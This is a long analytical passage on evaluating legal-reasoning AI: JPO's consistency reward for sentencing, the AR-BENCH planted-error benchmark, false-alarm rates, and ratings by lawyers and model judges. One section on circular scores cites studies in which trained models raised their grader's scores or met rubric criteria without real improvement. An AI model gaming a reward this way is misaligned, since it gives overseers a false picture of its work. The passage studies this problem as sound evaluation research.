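Without the consistency reward, the Full-Chain score falls to 0.682, about the same as with reinforcement learning on outcomes alone and below both other methods. JPO's lead on Full-Chain Consistency therefore comes mostly from being trained on that measure.

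The comparison with larger commercial models has a similar problem. The 3B model scored 0.791 after JPO, compared with 0.771 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.744 for GPT-5.2, both of which are now out of date. The charge-to-sentence link measures how well a model matches the averages in JPO-Dataset, and neither of the larger models had been trained on that dataset.

Removing the consistency reward also lowered the sentence score, from 0.536 to 0.481. This is better evidence for the reward, because the sentence score compares the model's sentences with the courts' sentences in new cases. Learning what is typical probably helps a model predict, since an answer near the average will usually be less wrong than one far from it when the facts leave the right sentence uncertain. This fits with the finding that removing the charge-to-sentence link alone reduced the sentence score more than removing either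 of the other links. But a more accurate sentence can still contradict the model's stated reasons.

### Why a higher score may not mean better reasoning

Training a model on a score and then reporting that score is circular, because training favours any change that raises the score, including changes unrelated to what the score is meant to measure. With JPO, one such change is to move every sentence closer to the mean for its charge. Full-Chain Consistency could then rise even if fewer sentences followed from their stated reasons.

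The problem is well known in machine translation. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) had a model write 20 candidate translations of each text and used COMET, an automatic quality score, to pick one. Compared with ordinary output, the average COMET score for English to Chinese rose from 87.22 to 88.38, but chrF, a score based on matching character sequences, fell from 43.23 to 39.75. They also found that evaluating with a closely related score doesn't remove the bias, because that score tends to be inflated too.

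In reinforcement learning, the two kinds of score can move in opposite directions during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o mini's grades as the reward. At regular intervals, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded Qwen3-8B's answers to a separate set of questions. Both grades rose at first, but Claude's then peaked at 31.2 percent and declined, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72 percent.

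Some of that divergence came from GPT-4o mini giving credit for criteria the answers hadn't met. A program that computes the charge-to-sentence score doesn't make such mistakes, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that correct grading isn't enough if the criteria leave out important failures. Its trained model won when judges applied the listed criteria but lost when they compared the answers as a whole. The most important criterion JPO leaves out is whether the sentence fits the stated factors.

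Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning scores are tied to the reward, and treat accuracy as their main evidence. They also recalculated the sentence score with constants from 1 to 5 in place of the 3 used in training, and JPO scored higher than supervised training each time. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't depend on that constant, but this check can't show that Full-Chain Consistency measures better reasoning. For that claim, they rely mainly on ratings by legal experts.

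### What the experts' ratings support

Three legal experts read the four-step reasoning of three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 800 test cases and marked each step as satisfactory or not. They didn't know which version had written which text, and the order varied from case to case. Their agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives the average rating for each step and the correlation between the experts' ratings and the matching link score.

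| Step | Before training | After supervised training | After JPO | Correlation with link score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.88 | – |
| Articles | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Charge | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Sentence | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The ratings are good evidence that JPO improved the written reasoning, since the experts' judgments played no part in the reward. The sentencing step improved most, from 0.47 to 0.70. An earlier pilot with a single reviewer and 400 cases found almost the same change, from 0.49 to 0.71. So JPO doesn't seem to have caused the kind of decline that Yang and colleagues observed. (Kang and colleagues also report ratings by language models and a test with edited facts.)

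But the experts compared supervised training with full JPO, which also rewards accuracy and structure, so the improvement might have been just as large without the consistency reward. To find out, the experts would have to rate the version of JPO trained without that reward.

The rank correlations bear more directly on the link scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the answers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The charge-to-sentence link has the lowest, at 0.64. Kang and colleagues say this is to be expected, because an average for the charge can't fully represent the mitigating and aggravating circumstances of a case. The correlation for Full-Chain Consistency is 0.72, but it is unclear what that figure means because it uses an "overall" expert rating, and Kang and colleagues describe ratings only for the four separate steps.

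A correlation of 0.64 is still fairly high for a score that ignores the factors, possibly because most unsatisfactory sentences were also unusual. If a model gives ten years for a minor theft, an expert will rate the sentence poorly and the formula will give it a low score. It is unclear whether Kang and colleagues calculated the correlations within one version of the model or across all three. If they combined the versions, some of the correlation would come from the untrained model doing badly on both measures and JPO doing well on both. That part of the correlation would tell us little about whether the score can be used to pick out the bad sentences among one model's answers.

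The experts' marks also don't distinguish between the possible faults in a sentencing step. An expert could reject a step because the sentence was too far from a reasonable one, because the model had missed a factor, or because the sentence contradicted the stated reasons, and only the last is inconsistency. A more direct test would give experts pairs of answers with the same charge and sentence but different factors, so that the sentence follows from the reasons in only one answer of each pair. The charge-to-sentence score would be identical within every pair, so it could do no better than chance at identifying the consistent answer.

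### Cases with several charges or defendants

JPO-Dataset contains only single-defendant cases, which average 1.02 charges. Kang and colleagues therefore collected 1,000 cases with several charges and 800 with several defendants, and tested the same Qwen2.5-7B models on them without further training.

| Cases | Sentence score, supervised | Sentence score, JPO | Full-Chain, supervised | Full-Chain, JPO |
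|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test cases | 0.422 | 0.551 | 0.681 | 0.806 |
| Several charges | 0.348 | 0.452 | 0.579 | 0.695 |
| Several defendants | 0.246 | 0.351 | 0.437 | 0.558 |

The JPO model still scored higher than the supervised model, but both did much worse than on ordinary cases. With several defendants, even the JPO model's sentence score was lower than the supervised model's on ordinary cases. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the need to work out who did what, which the models had not been trained to do.

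For cases with several charges, some of the fall in Full-Chain Consistency may come from the formula itself. The charge-to-sentence score compares a single sentence with the usual sentence for each charge, but a court that convicts someone of two offences combines the terms. If one charge has a mean of 60 months and a standard deviation of 20, and the other has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 6, a court that considers both offences typical can set a total between 60 and 72 months. A total of 66 months scores 0.96 for the first charge and practically 0 for the second, which averages to 0.48.

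A model that left out the second charge and gave the same total would score 0.96. It would probably also cite one article fewer, so the 0.5 limit on the fact-to-article link would no longer apply. So Full-Chain Consistency can be higher for an answer that omits an offence. The accuracy part of the reward penalises the omission and has four times the weight of the consistency part, so JPO probably doesn't train models to drop charges. But Full-Chain Consistency is an unreliable measure of reasoning in these cases. The fall in the sentence score, from 0.551 to 0.452, is clearer evidence that these cases were harder for the model.

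When a case has several defendants, the average sentence for the charge also hides legally important differences between them. The leader of a robbery and an accomplice who kept watch may be convicted of the same offence, and the charge-to-sentence score would then use the same expected sentence for both.

### The remaining errors

Kang and colleagues also sorted JPO's remaining errors by type. The percentages are shares of those errors, so they don't show how many answers contained an error.

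| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Missing secondary article | 27.5% |
| Right charge, wrong sentence band | 25.3% |
| Confusion between similar charges | 21.6% |
| Incomplete reasoning about mitigating or aggravating factors | 16.7% |
| Format that the program can't read | 8.9% |

The fact-to-article link may contribute slightly to the most common error. If two correct articles have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, citing both instead of only the first lowers the link's score from 0.9 to 0.5. The reward for accurate articles has the opposite effect and is probably stronger, but Kang and colleagues don't publish its exact weight.

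Wrong sentence bands and incomplete reasoning about factors make up 42 percent of the errors. Comparing a sentence with the average for the charge misses most of these. A sentence in the wrong band may even be closer to the average than the right sentence is, as with the robbery that caused a death. Adding a reward for identifying the right factors, as *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* does, wouldn't be enough, because a model could list them and still output a typical sentence.

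A more specific average would help. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a Chinese study of how AI could support judges, trained a neural network on 460,486 judgments to predict the sentence in each case, and flagged judgments whose sentences were unusually far from the prediction. Such a prediction can be higher for a robbery that caused a death than for an ordinary one. To measure consistency, the network would have to predict the sentence from the reasons stated in the opinion instead of the facts of the case. Like the weights that Jin and colleagues estimated, its predictions would still reflect sentencing practice rather than the law.

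*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) instead represents the sentence as a number that must lie within a statutory range, and treats aggravating and mitigating factors as changes to that range. A score built this way could distinguish a 30-month sentence for an accomplice from the same sentence for someone who had only admitted guilt.

JPO's own output would allow a simpler check. A program could read the base sentence and the factors from the fourth step and test whether the final sentence moved in the right direction. Li's case would pass, because the only factor was mitigating and the sentence went from about 12 months to 10. The other published response, about a man who struck someone with the back of a sickle, couldn't be checked this way because it gives no specific base sentence. It places the injuries in the range of up to three years and then goes straight to eight months. The training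 instructions would need to require a number for the base sentence.

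## Testing error detectors on judgments with planted mistakes

A program, lawyer or language model that checks a sentence against its stated reasons may miss errors or report ones that aren't there. Researchers can test such a checker by planting a mistake in a real judgment and seeing whether the checker finds it. They know what it should find, but the result depends heavily on how large the mistake is and how well they hide it.

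To build *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments, each with a single defendant, planted errors in 7,158 and left the other 1,542 as the courts wrote them. A model has three tasks. In detection, it decides whether a judgment contains an error. In classification, it identifies whether the error concerns the charge, the prison term or the fine. In correction, it is told the type of error and has to supply the right charge, term or amount. The intended use is reviewing finished judgments, since Chinese prosecutors can challenge a judgment even after it becomes final.

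### How the errors enter the judgment

| Planted error | Judgments | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong charge | 2,971 | Charge, reasons and punishment come from a similar case with an easily confused charge |
| Omitted charge | 139 | One of several charges remains, with reasons and punishment from a similar case |
| Term outside the limits | 373 | The term moves out of the range for its level of seriousness |
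| Failure to consider factors | 1,946 | The term moves to the far end of its range, and the factor disappears from the reasons |
| Fine outside a fixed range | 1,395 | The fine moves out of the range |
| Fine outside a proportional range | 334 | The fine moves outside the permitted multiple of the amount involved |

(The numbers for the two types of term error follow from the factor labels, because Li and colleagues used judgments without sentencing factors for the first type and judgments with them for the second.)

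The two term errors are the most relevant to consistency. To create a term outside the limits, the construction rule changes only the number. In the published example, a woman sold false tax invoices with a total face value of about 15.6 million yuan. The court noted her guilty plea and the return of her profits, and sentenced her to 12 months. The altered judgment gives the same reasons for a sentence of 74 months.

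The rule for planting a failure to consider factors uses the minimum of the range, *m*, and the maximum, *M*. If the judgment has a mitigating factor and the real term is in the lower half of the range, the new term is between 0.9*M* and *M*. If it has an aggravating factor and the real term is in the upper half, the new term is between *m* and 1.1*m*.

Ordinary robbery carries 36 to 120 months, so the midpoint is 78. A mitigated sentence of 36 to 78 months becomes one of 108 to 120 months, and an aggravated sentence of 78 to 120 months becomes one of 36 to 39.6 months. If the petrol-station court had named only the admission of guilt, its 42-month sentence would have become at least 108 months.

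Even the smallest possible changes are large, at 30 months for a mitigated sentence (raised from 78 to 108) and 38.4 months for an aggravated one (lowered from 78 to 39.6).

Nearly all the errors are also in the same direction. Of the 1,946 judgments with a neglected factor, 1,938 neglect a mitigating factor and only eight an aggravating one. A program that flagged every term in the top tenth of its range would therefore catch almost all of them without reading the reasons. It would probably raise few false alarms too, since Bai found that real sentences tend to be well below the middle of the range. Li and colleagues don't report a score for such a program, so we can't tell how much of a model's success on these judgments comes from legal reasoning.

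### Why large errors say little about small ones

Real mistakes can be much smaller than the planted ones. In the Beijing appeal described earlier, the court reduced a sentence by three months, a tenth of the smallest change the rule allows for a mitigated robbery. A detector that catches a change from 42 months to 110 may well miss a change from 42 to 50, and AR-BENCH can't show whether it does.

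It is also hard to say when a small change becomes an error. A term of 50 months for a robbery with an admission of guilt is lawful and fits the reasons. A planted term of 110 months can reasonably be called an error, but even that is not strictly impossible, because the judgment doesn't give its base sentence. Under the detection instructions, models should report only explicit conflicts and ignore reasonable variation in sentencing, so a model that followed them would be right to let many small changes pass.

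The published examples contain clues that have little to do with sentencing law. In one case, the defendant let someone else use his bank account to collect illegal deposits, then surrendered voluntarily. The court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to six months, and the planted error changed this to 55 months. But the case facts still include the prosecution's recommendation of less than one year. A detector can find the error just by comparing the two numbers, a shortcut that Chang and colleagues prevented in their own test.

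Deleting the factor also leaves traces. In the English version of this example, the original states that the defendant "truthfully confessed to his criminal conduct". The altered version keeps "his criminal conduct" without the verb, so the sentence makes no sense. The altered version still mentions a guilty plea and a first offence, which the court had treated as grounds for leniency. Some of the awkwardness may come from the translation, but a detector could flag the passage simply because it is garbled.

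Borrowing reasons from another case creates a different clue. In the omitted-charge example, a drunk taxi driver hit a car and then kicked and punched a police officer. The altered judgment leaves out the charge of obstructing the police, but it also revokes a probation that the facts never mention, so a reader could tell that something was wrong without noticing the missing charge.

Testing each error on a model before including it can remove the easy ones. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors that language models inserted into scientific papers, discarded the errors that a model could find. Only 39 percent of the errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 percent of those written by GPT-5 passed this filter. A similar filter would probably remove many of the 110-month robberies. It should not be the only control on difficulty, though, because another model may easily find the errors that the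 first one misses.

### What the detector gets to read

A planted error tests different abilities depending on which parts of the judgment the detector sees. Li and colleagues compared five combinations of parts, each including the case facts and the altered ruling. The table shows how accurately Qwen3-Max, a large general model from September 2025, detected errors with each combination.

| Added to the facts and altered ruling | Detection accuracy |
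|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.79% |
| Original reasons | 97.06% |
| Original reasons and the text of the relevant articles | 95.79% |
| Altered reasons | 94.63% |
| Altered reasons and the text of the wrongly cited articles | 92.79% |

When the detector is given no added information, it has to work out a suitable punishment from the facts and compare it with the ruling, which tests accuracy. When it is given the original reasons, it can compare them directly with the ruling, which comes closest to testing consistency. For example, the detector can identify a mismatch if the reasons include the defendant's surrender but the sentence is near the maximum.

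Li and colleagues consider the setting with altered reasons the most realistic, because a flawed judgment normally comes with flawed reasons. But when a neglected factor is removed from the reasons, their mismatch with the sentence disappears too. The detector then has to find the factor, such as a surrender, in the facts and identify its omission from the reasons. If the court mentioned the factor only in its reasons, as it might with an admission at trial, the detector cannot detect the omission. This problem does not arise for terms outside the limits, because the reasons are the same in both versions.

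The gain from the original reasons, from 91.79 to 97.06 percent, may not show that Qwen3-Max can detect a sentence that doesn't fit its reasons, because these figures appear to cover only judgments with a wrong charge. The scores with altered reasons match, to two decimal places, those Li and colleagues report for wrong charges in their breakdown by type of error.

The classification scores support the same conclusion. They are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 for each possible answer. With altered reasons, Qwen3-Max classified 96.67 percent of errors correctly, but its macro F1 was 49.15. These scores would result if every error in the test were of the same type. The F1 for that type would be 98.3 and the F1 for the type that the model sometimes named by mistake would be 0, which average to 49.15.

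The original reasons make a wrong charge very easy to detect. In one example, the reasons find a man guilty of contract fraud and the altered ruling convicts him of fraud, so the detector only has to compare the two names. It can also copy the correct charge from the reasons, which may be why correction accuracy rises from 86.30 to 97.71 percent. It can't do the same for a prison term, because the reasons don't state the correct number. Li and colleagues don't report separate results for term errors with the original reasons, so the experiment closest to a consistency test has not yet been published.

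Surprisingly, the altered reasons also helped, compared with no reasons, even though they argue for the wrong charge and might be expected to mislead the model. They may have helped because they come from another case and contain details that don't match the facts. The text of the law slightly reduced accuracy in both comparisons. Li and colleagues suggest that it adds noise.

### Fourteen models and their false alarms

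The main experiment tested 14 models on all the error types. Most of the models are from 2025 and have since been superseded. About 80 percent of the judgments were flawed, so a program that always reported an error would be right about 80 percent of the time. Five of the models scored lower than that.

Accuracy also hides how the models differ. Li and colleagues don't publish the share of correct judgments that each model wrongly flagged, but we can estimate it. Macro recall is the average of two rates, the share of flawed judgments that the model flagged and the share of correct ones that it accepted. Accuracy combines the same two rates, weighted by the number of judgments of each kind. If *s* is the first rate and *c* the second, then

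accuracy ≈ 0.8*s* + 0.2*c*

macro recall = (*s* + *c*)/2.

Solving the two equations gives the estimates in the middle columns of the table below. The weight of 0.8 is slightly lower than the share of judgments in the dataset that are flawed (82 percent), but it reproduces the published precision figures better.

| Model | Detection accuracy | Flawed judgments flagged | Correct judgments flagged | Correction accuracy |
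|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92.3% | 98% | 29% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92.0% | 94% | 14% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 89.3% | 98% | 46% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 87.5% | 87% | 9% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.4% | 87% | 16% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 78% | 6% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat | 78.9% | 78% | 17% | 65.7% |
| LawLLM-7B | 26.3% | 8% | 1% | 31.3% |

Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Max have almost the same accuracy, but Kimi-K2-Thinking flagged about twice as many correct judgments. This matters in practice because most real judgments are presumably correct. Suppose a court reviews 1,000 judgments, of which 50 contain errors this large. At these rates, Kimi-K2-Thinking would flag 49 of the flawed judgments and about 275 of the correct ones. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking would flag about 43 and 86, so a much larger share of its warnings would be correct, even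 though its accuracy on AR-BENCH is almost five points lower.

Reasoning at length seems to help, since DeepSeek-V3.2 did better at both detection and correction with its thinking mode than without it. The two models specialised in Chinese law did worst at detection. LawLLM-7B accepted nearly everything, and Farui-Plus reached only 48.1 percent.

Some of the flags counted as false alarms may be correct. In the contract fraud example, the supposedly correct judgment cites Article 244 of the Criminal Law, which concerns forced labour. Contract fraud is in Article 224. This may be only a typing error, but a model that correctly flagged it would still be penalised.

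### Finding an error and knowing the right term

The breakdown by error type seems to show results for Qwen3-Max with altered reasons. Detection scores are macro F1, averaged over flawed and correct judgments. The last column gives the share of corrections within 10 percent of the original term or fine. *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019) used this measure for predicting sentences.

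| Planted error | Detection | Corrections within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong charge | 91.47 | – |
| Omitted charge | 87.41 | – |
| Term outside the limits | 91.19 | 31.13% |
| Failure to consider factors | 91.30 | 28.74% |
| Fine outside a fixed range | 80.78 | 52.84% |
| Fine outside a proportional range | 68.57 | 34.33% |

Qwen3-Max's score of 91.19 for terms outside the limits is the best published evidence on consistency in AR-BENCH, because the reasons in these judgments are intact. It suggests that the model usually detects when a sentence belongs to the wrong level of an offence. However, the score comes from a few hundred judgments, and the model could have used the facts alone. Its score for neglected factors is just as high, even though the factor is missing from the reasons, which is consistent with the suspicion that a very long sentence is easy to detect on its own.

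Li and colleagues also report macro F1 for classification, and take scores between 42 and 49 as a sign that classifying errors is inherently difficult. But each score covers a single type of error, so the averaging problem described above keeps nearly all of them below 50. Converted back to accuracy, the scores are about 94 percent for terms outside the limits and 95 percent for neglected factors.

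Correcting the errors is much harder. Qwen3-Max's corrections came within 10 percent of the court's term for fewer than a third of the term errors. For a true term of 42 months, that means an answer between 38 and 46. The system that Chen and colleagues designed in 2019 met the same standard in 19.3 percent of cases when it predicted the total term from the prosecution's account. The two tests used different data, but the comparison suggests that correcting a term is mostly the same problem as predicting it.

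A low correction score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's legal reasoning failed. In the petrol-station case, replacing 110 months with 55 would fix the error but would be marked wrong.

The other correction score, which Li and colleagues call ImpScore, is too lenient. It appears to be the stepped score from the CAIL2018 competition, which still gives 0.8 for a log distance between 0.2 and 0.4, according to *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction*. If the real term was 78 months and the planted one is 108, the log distance is 0.32, so a model that left the error unchanged would get 0.8. Qwen3-Max averaged 0.67 for neglected factors.

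### People compared with Qwen3-Max

Li and colleagues also gave 150 judgments to human annotators and compared them with Qwen3-Max. All the scores are macro F1.

| Task | People | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 49.50 | 48.46 |
| Classification | 100.00 | 92.03 |
| Correction | 70.10 | 53.81 |

People lead clearly on correction but only slightly on detection, where both scores look very low. Qwen3-Max scored 88.03 on the full dataset, so a drop to 48.46 on a random sample would be surprising. Probably all the judgments scored for detection contained errors, which would keep the macro F1 just below 50 for anyone who missed a few. If so, people found about 98 percent of the errors and Qwen3-Max about 94 percent, so the model missed roughly three times as many.

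If the sample contained only flawed judgments, the comparison doesn't show how often people raise false alarms, and someone who flagged everything would have done best. The annotators' level of skill is also unclear. Three graduate students, all co-authors, planted the errors after a prosecutor explained the common types to them. If the same students were the annotators, they knew what kinds of changes to look for. The annotators scored 70.10 on correction, so even people often don't arrive at the court's answer.

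### A test for reasons and sentences

A test of consistency would leave the reasons unchanged and alter only the prison term. It would also need judgments whose reasons imply a definite range of terms, so that a term can be labeled an error without relying on the court's original number. Since Chinese judgments rarely disclose a base sentence, researchers would have to select the few that do or add one with a lawyer's help.

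Researchers could then vary the size of the planted error. Suppose an opinion on ordinary robbery sets a base sentence of 60 months and cites only one factor, a confession, which allows a reduction of up to 20 percent. This reasoning supports any term from 48 months to just under 60.

| Term | Relation to the reasons | Months outside the implied range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 months | Consistent | 0 |
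| 47 months | Reduction slightly too large | 1 |
| 36 months | Reduction twice the permitted size | 12 |
| 62 months | Increase despite a mitigating factor | About 2 |
| 75 months | Larger increase | About 15 |
| 110 months | Increase as large as in AR-BENCH | About 50 |

All six terms are within the statutory range, so a range check would accept them. Results for each error size would show where a detector starts to fail. *FinVerBench* (2026), a test on company accounts, also groups its planted errors by type and size.

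Ordinary programs may catch very small errors better than language models do. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a test on research claims, a rule-based checker found all 553 planted faults, while a language model with the same evidence found 61.8 percent. In one case, the model accepted 84.75 where the claim required 84.77. Sentencing rules are less exact than these numerical checks, and a program still needs someone to extract the factors correctly. Combining the two methods may work better. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), rules detected 71 percent of planted medical errors, a majority vote of language models detected 87 percent, and the two together detected 97 percent. However, combining detectors can also increase false alarms.

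The test needs many correct judgments as controls, including unusual ones such as a 30-month sentence for an accomplice to robbery. A sentence of 110 months is also consistent if the opinion starts from a base sentence of 100 months and cites the use of weapons as the only factor. If each unusual sentence length appears equally often with reasons that support it and reasons that don't, a detector can't succeed by flagging extreme numbers.

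In FinVerBench, seven of the 14 models with complete results, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, reported an error in every correct financial statement. They also found every planted error, so they would have scored perfectly on a test without error-free controls. The models often did the arithmetic correctly but mistook harmless differences in simplified accounts for errors. A model checking criminal sentences could likewise mistake a lawful but unexplained reduction for an error.

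Lawyers would also have to review the unaltered control judgments, because real judgments already contain errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers. A panel examined what the systems flagged in unaltered copies, and a flag counted as false only if the panel found it clearly wrong.

A detector should also have to identify the error, since it can flag a flawed judgment for an unrelated reason, such as garbled wording. In *From Prose to Properties*, one model flagged a gap between 10.9 and 11.0 when the planted fault was a gap between 29.8 and 30.8. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test on contracts with planted contradictions, requires the passage, an explanation and any law that the passage violates. For a criminal sentence, the detector could name the factor involved and say whether the term is too long or too short.

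The planted errors should resemble those that occur in practice. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted 234 published newspaper corrections by type, then created artificial errors of the most common types, in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*. GPT-5.4 detected these artificial errors with a word-level F1 of only 52 percent. For sentencing, researchers could start from appeal decisions that changed the length of a sentence, excluding those based on new circumstances, such as compensation paid after the trial.

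Errors in real court judgments may still differ from those in opinions that language models write, so a detector also needs testing on unaltered model output. The clinical study tested its rule-based checker on 587 unaltered runs in which an AI agent had passed the original benchmark, and the checker flagged nine. In each, the agent had correctly placed no order for the patient, but it had never looked up the laboratory result that would have justified the decision.

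## Ratings by lawyers and by language models

An opinion newly written by a language model has no known answer to check against, unlike one with a planted error, so a rater has to read it and decide whether the sentence follows from the reasons. Researchers have used lawyers as raters and, more cheaply, other language models, called model judges. The question given to the raters determines what their ratings measure.

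### Four questions about the same two opinions

The court imposed 42 months for the petrol-station robbery. Of two invented opinions on the case, Opinion A wrongly states that the men used firearms, notes the admission of guilt and imposes 130 months. Opinion B describes the robbery correctly, cites the weapons and the admission, and imposes 30 months.

| Question | Opinion A | Opinion B |
|---|---|---|
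| Which is the better judgment? | | Probably this one |
| Do the facts support the stated factors? | No | Yes |
| How far is the sentence from the court's? | 88 months | 12 months |
| Taking the stated reasons as true, do they permit the sentence? | Yes | No |

Opinion B does better on every question except the last, which is the only one about consistency. The phrase "taking the stated reasons as true" is essential because a lawyer who notices the invented firearms would otherwise reasonably give opinion A a lower rating, and the rating would mix an error about the facts with an error about the sentence.

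### Rating how well an explanation is linked to the outcome

*Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (Nigam, Deroy and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to rate the connection directly. In it, models predicted whether the Supreme Court of India would accept an appeal and explained their predictions. Three legal experts then rated 25 explanations by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now long out of date, from 1 to 5 for Clarity and for Linking.

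Linking is "the degree to which the explanation is logically connected to the final outcome". A score of 1 means a disconnected explanation, 3 means moderate linking with some gaps, and 5 means strong and coherent linking. The experts agreed substantially on Linking, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.64 for Clarity.

The table shows the average ratings for six versions of the task, along with the F1 of the model's predictions on the full test set. "Step by step" means the prompt included an instruction to reason in steps.

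| Information given to the model | Prediction F1 | Clarity | Linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.695 | 3.13 | 3.66 |
| Facts, step by step | 0.705 | 3.20 | 3.73 |
| Facts, statutes and precedents | 0.696 | 3.20 | 3.80 |
| The above and lower-court rulings | 0.717 | 3.33 | 3.87 |
| The above and the parties' arguments | 0.737 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| All of this, step by step | 0.740 | 3.73 | 4.27 |

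It is unclear whether Linking measures consistency, because "final outcome" could mean the model's prediction or the court's decision. Nigam and colleagues describe Linking both as support for the predicted decision and as a connection to the outcome of the judgment. The experts read the real judgments before rating, so they knew when a prediction was wrong. In the table, Linking scores rise almost in step with accuracy. Better information may have improved both, but the same pattern would appear if the experts marked explanations down for supporting the wrong result.

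The six versions also rank in the same order on Linking as on Clarity, apart from one tie. The averages therefore don't show that the experts could tell a well-connected explanation from a well-written one.

The samples were probably also very small. Allowing for rounding, all twelve averages are multiples of 1/15, as they would be if three experts had each rated five explanations per version. If so, the gap between 4.00 and 4.27 is a difference of only four points summed over fifteen ratings.

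### Why adding up the parts doesn't test the link

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* replaces the single rating with many small questions. Its dataset, LEGIT, breaks each of 24,406 Korean judgments into the issues that the court had to decide. For every issue, a model judge determines whether an answer mentions it and whether the answer reaches the court's conclusion on it. The score out of 10 is

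LEGIT score = 5 × *o* + 2 × *v* + 3 × *w*,

where *o* is 1 if the final order is right and 0 otherwise, *v* is the share of issues that the answer covers, and *w* is the share that it both covers and decides correctly.

In one case, a person died with a rice cake in their mouth, and the beneficiaries of an insurance policy claimed 54 million won. The court accepted that the death was sudden and accidental but found too little evidence that choking was the cause, so the insurer owed nothing. The case has three issues under the final order: whether the insurer had to pay, whether the death was a sudden accident, and whether the person choked.

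The answer from OpenAI's o3 was based on the assumption that the person had choked, and it ordered the insurer to pay. That order follows from the answer's reasoning, but the order and two of the three issues are wrong, so the answer scores at most 3. An answer that contradicts itself could score higher. If it decided all three issues as the court did, including that the insurer owes nothing, and then ordered the insurer to pay, it would lose only the points for the order and score 5.

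Changing the weights would not make the score measure whether the stated reasoning is consistent with the sentence, because each part of the score compares a piece of the answer with the court's judgment rather than with another piece of the answer.

A separate analysis of the same labels comes closer to measuring consistency. It compares how often a model decides an issue correctly with how it decided the smaller issues beneath it. GPT-4.1 got the larger issue right 92 percent of the time when every smaller issue it covered was right, but only 34 percent of the time when at least one was wrong. This suggests that its conclusions usually depend on the smaller issues. The 34 percent could include conclusions that contradict the reasons given for them, but also cases where the mistake didn't affect the result.

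The total can also hide changes in the reasoning. Training Gemma-3-4B, a small model, with LEGIT scores as the reward raised its total from 4.02 to 4.81. Most of the gain came from the final order, while the score for covering issues fell from 1.19 to 1.07 out of 2.

LEGIT provides little evidence about prison terms because it excludes judgments whose outcome is at the judge's discretion, such as a choice between six months and two years in jail. Excluding them makes it possible to mark the final order as right or wrong, but leaves out the kind of decision a sentencing court makes.

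### Decisions that contradict their own rationale

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) checked whether decisions matched the reasons given for them. They repeated an experiment in which two legal scholars, Spamann and Klöhn, had asked 31 US federal judges to decide a simulated war crimes appeal. Each judge had up to an hour to affirm or reverse the conviction and explain the decision in a short paragraph. Three judges reversed, although their written reasons supported affirming. Spamann and Klöhn treated these reversals as mistakes and corrected their data.

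The experiment had four versions, which varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version, with summaries in place of the two longest documents. They found no mismatch in the 100 decisions, compared with about 10 percent for the judges.

If the three mismatches had fallen at random among the 131 decisions, there would be about a 1 percent chance that all three came from the human judges. But the 100 runs all come from one model deciding one case, so they are not comparable to 100 different judges. Posner and Saran also point out that the judges worked under a time limit and that, with only 31 judges, a few errors make a large percentage. They later ran several newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but report the mismatch check only for GPT-4o.

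Although there were no mismatches, 24 of the 100 decisions changed when Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with the same settings.

This check is also much easier than checking a prison term, because there are only two outcomes and a rationale often states which one it supports. The GPT-4o rationale that Posner and Saran reproduce ends by stating that the lower court's decision should be affirmed, so a reader only has to compare that statement with the recorded decision. The same check on a criminal sentence would compare the number in the reasons with the number in the ruling. It would pass an opinion that describes a fatal robbery and imposes 42 months, as long as both numbers were 42. To find the mismatch between the reasons and the sentence, the reader has to work out which terms the reasons permit.

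Stated reasons can match the outcome perfectly and still omit what influenced the decision. In a statistical model of the results, the human judges were 35 percentage points more likely to affirm the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, although sympathy should have had no legal relevance. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons. GPT-4o showed a similar effect when Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, and sympathy didn't appear in its reasons either.

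### What researchers ask model judges

Shi and colleagues used the least specific question in evaluating LegalChainReasoner, asking a language model which of two opinions was better. Such a preference may have little to do with consistency. Of the two oldest systems, AttS2S, which often convicted the wrong person of fraud, scored 0 and BART scored 20.16, although AttS2S had done far better when each sentence was checked against its stated situation.

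The model judge correctly rejected opinions about the wrong person. But when it picks one opinion over another, we can't tell whether it did so because of the facts, the style, the sentence or the fit between them.

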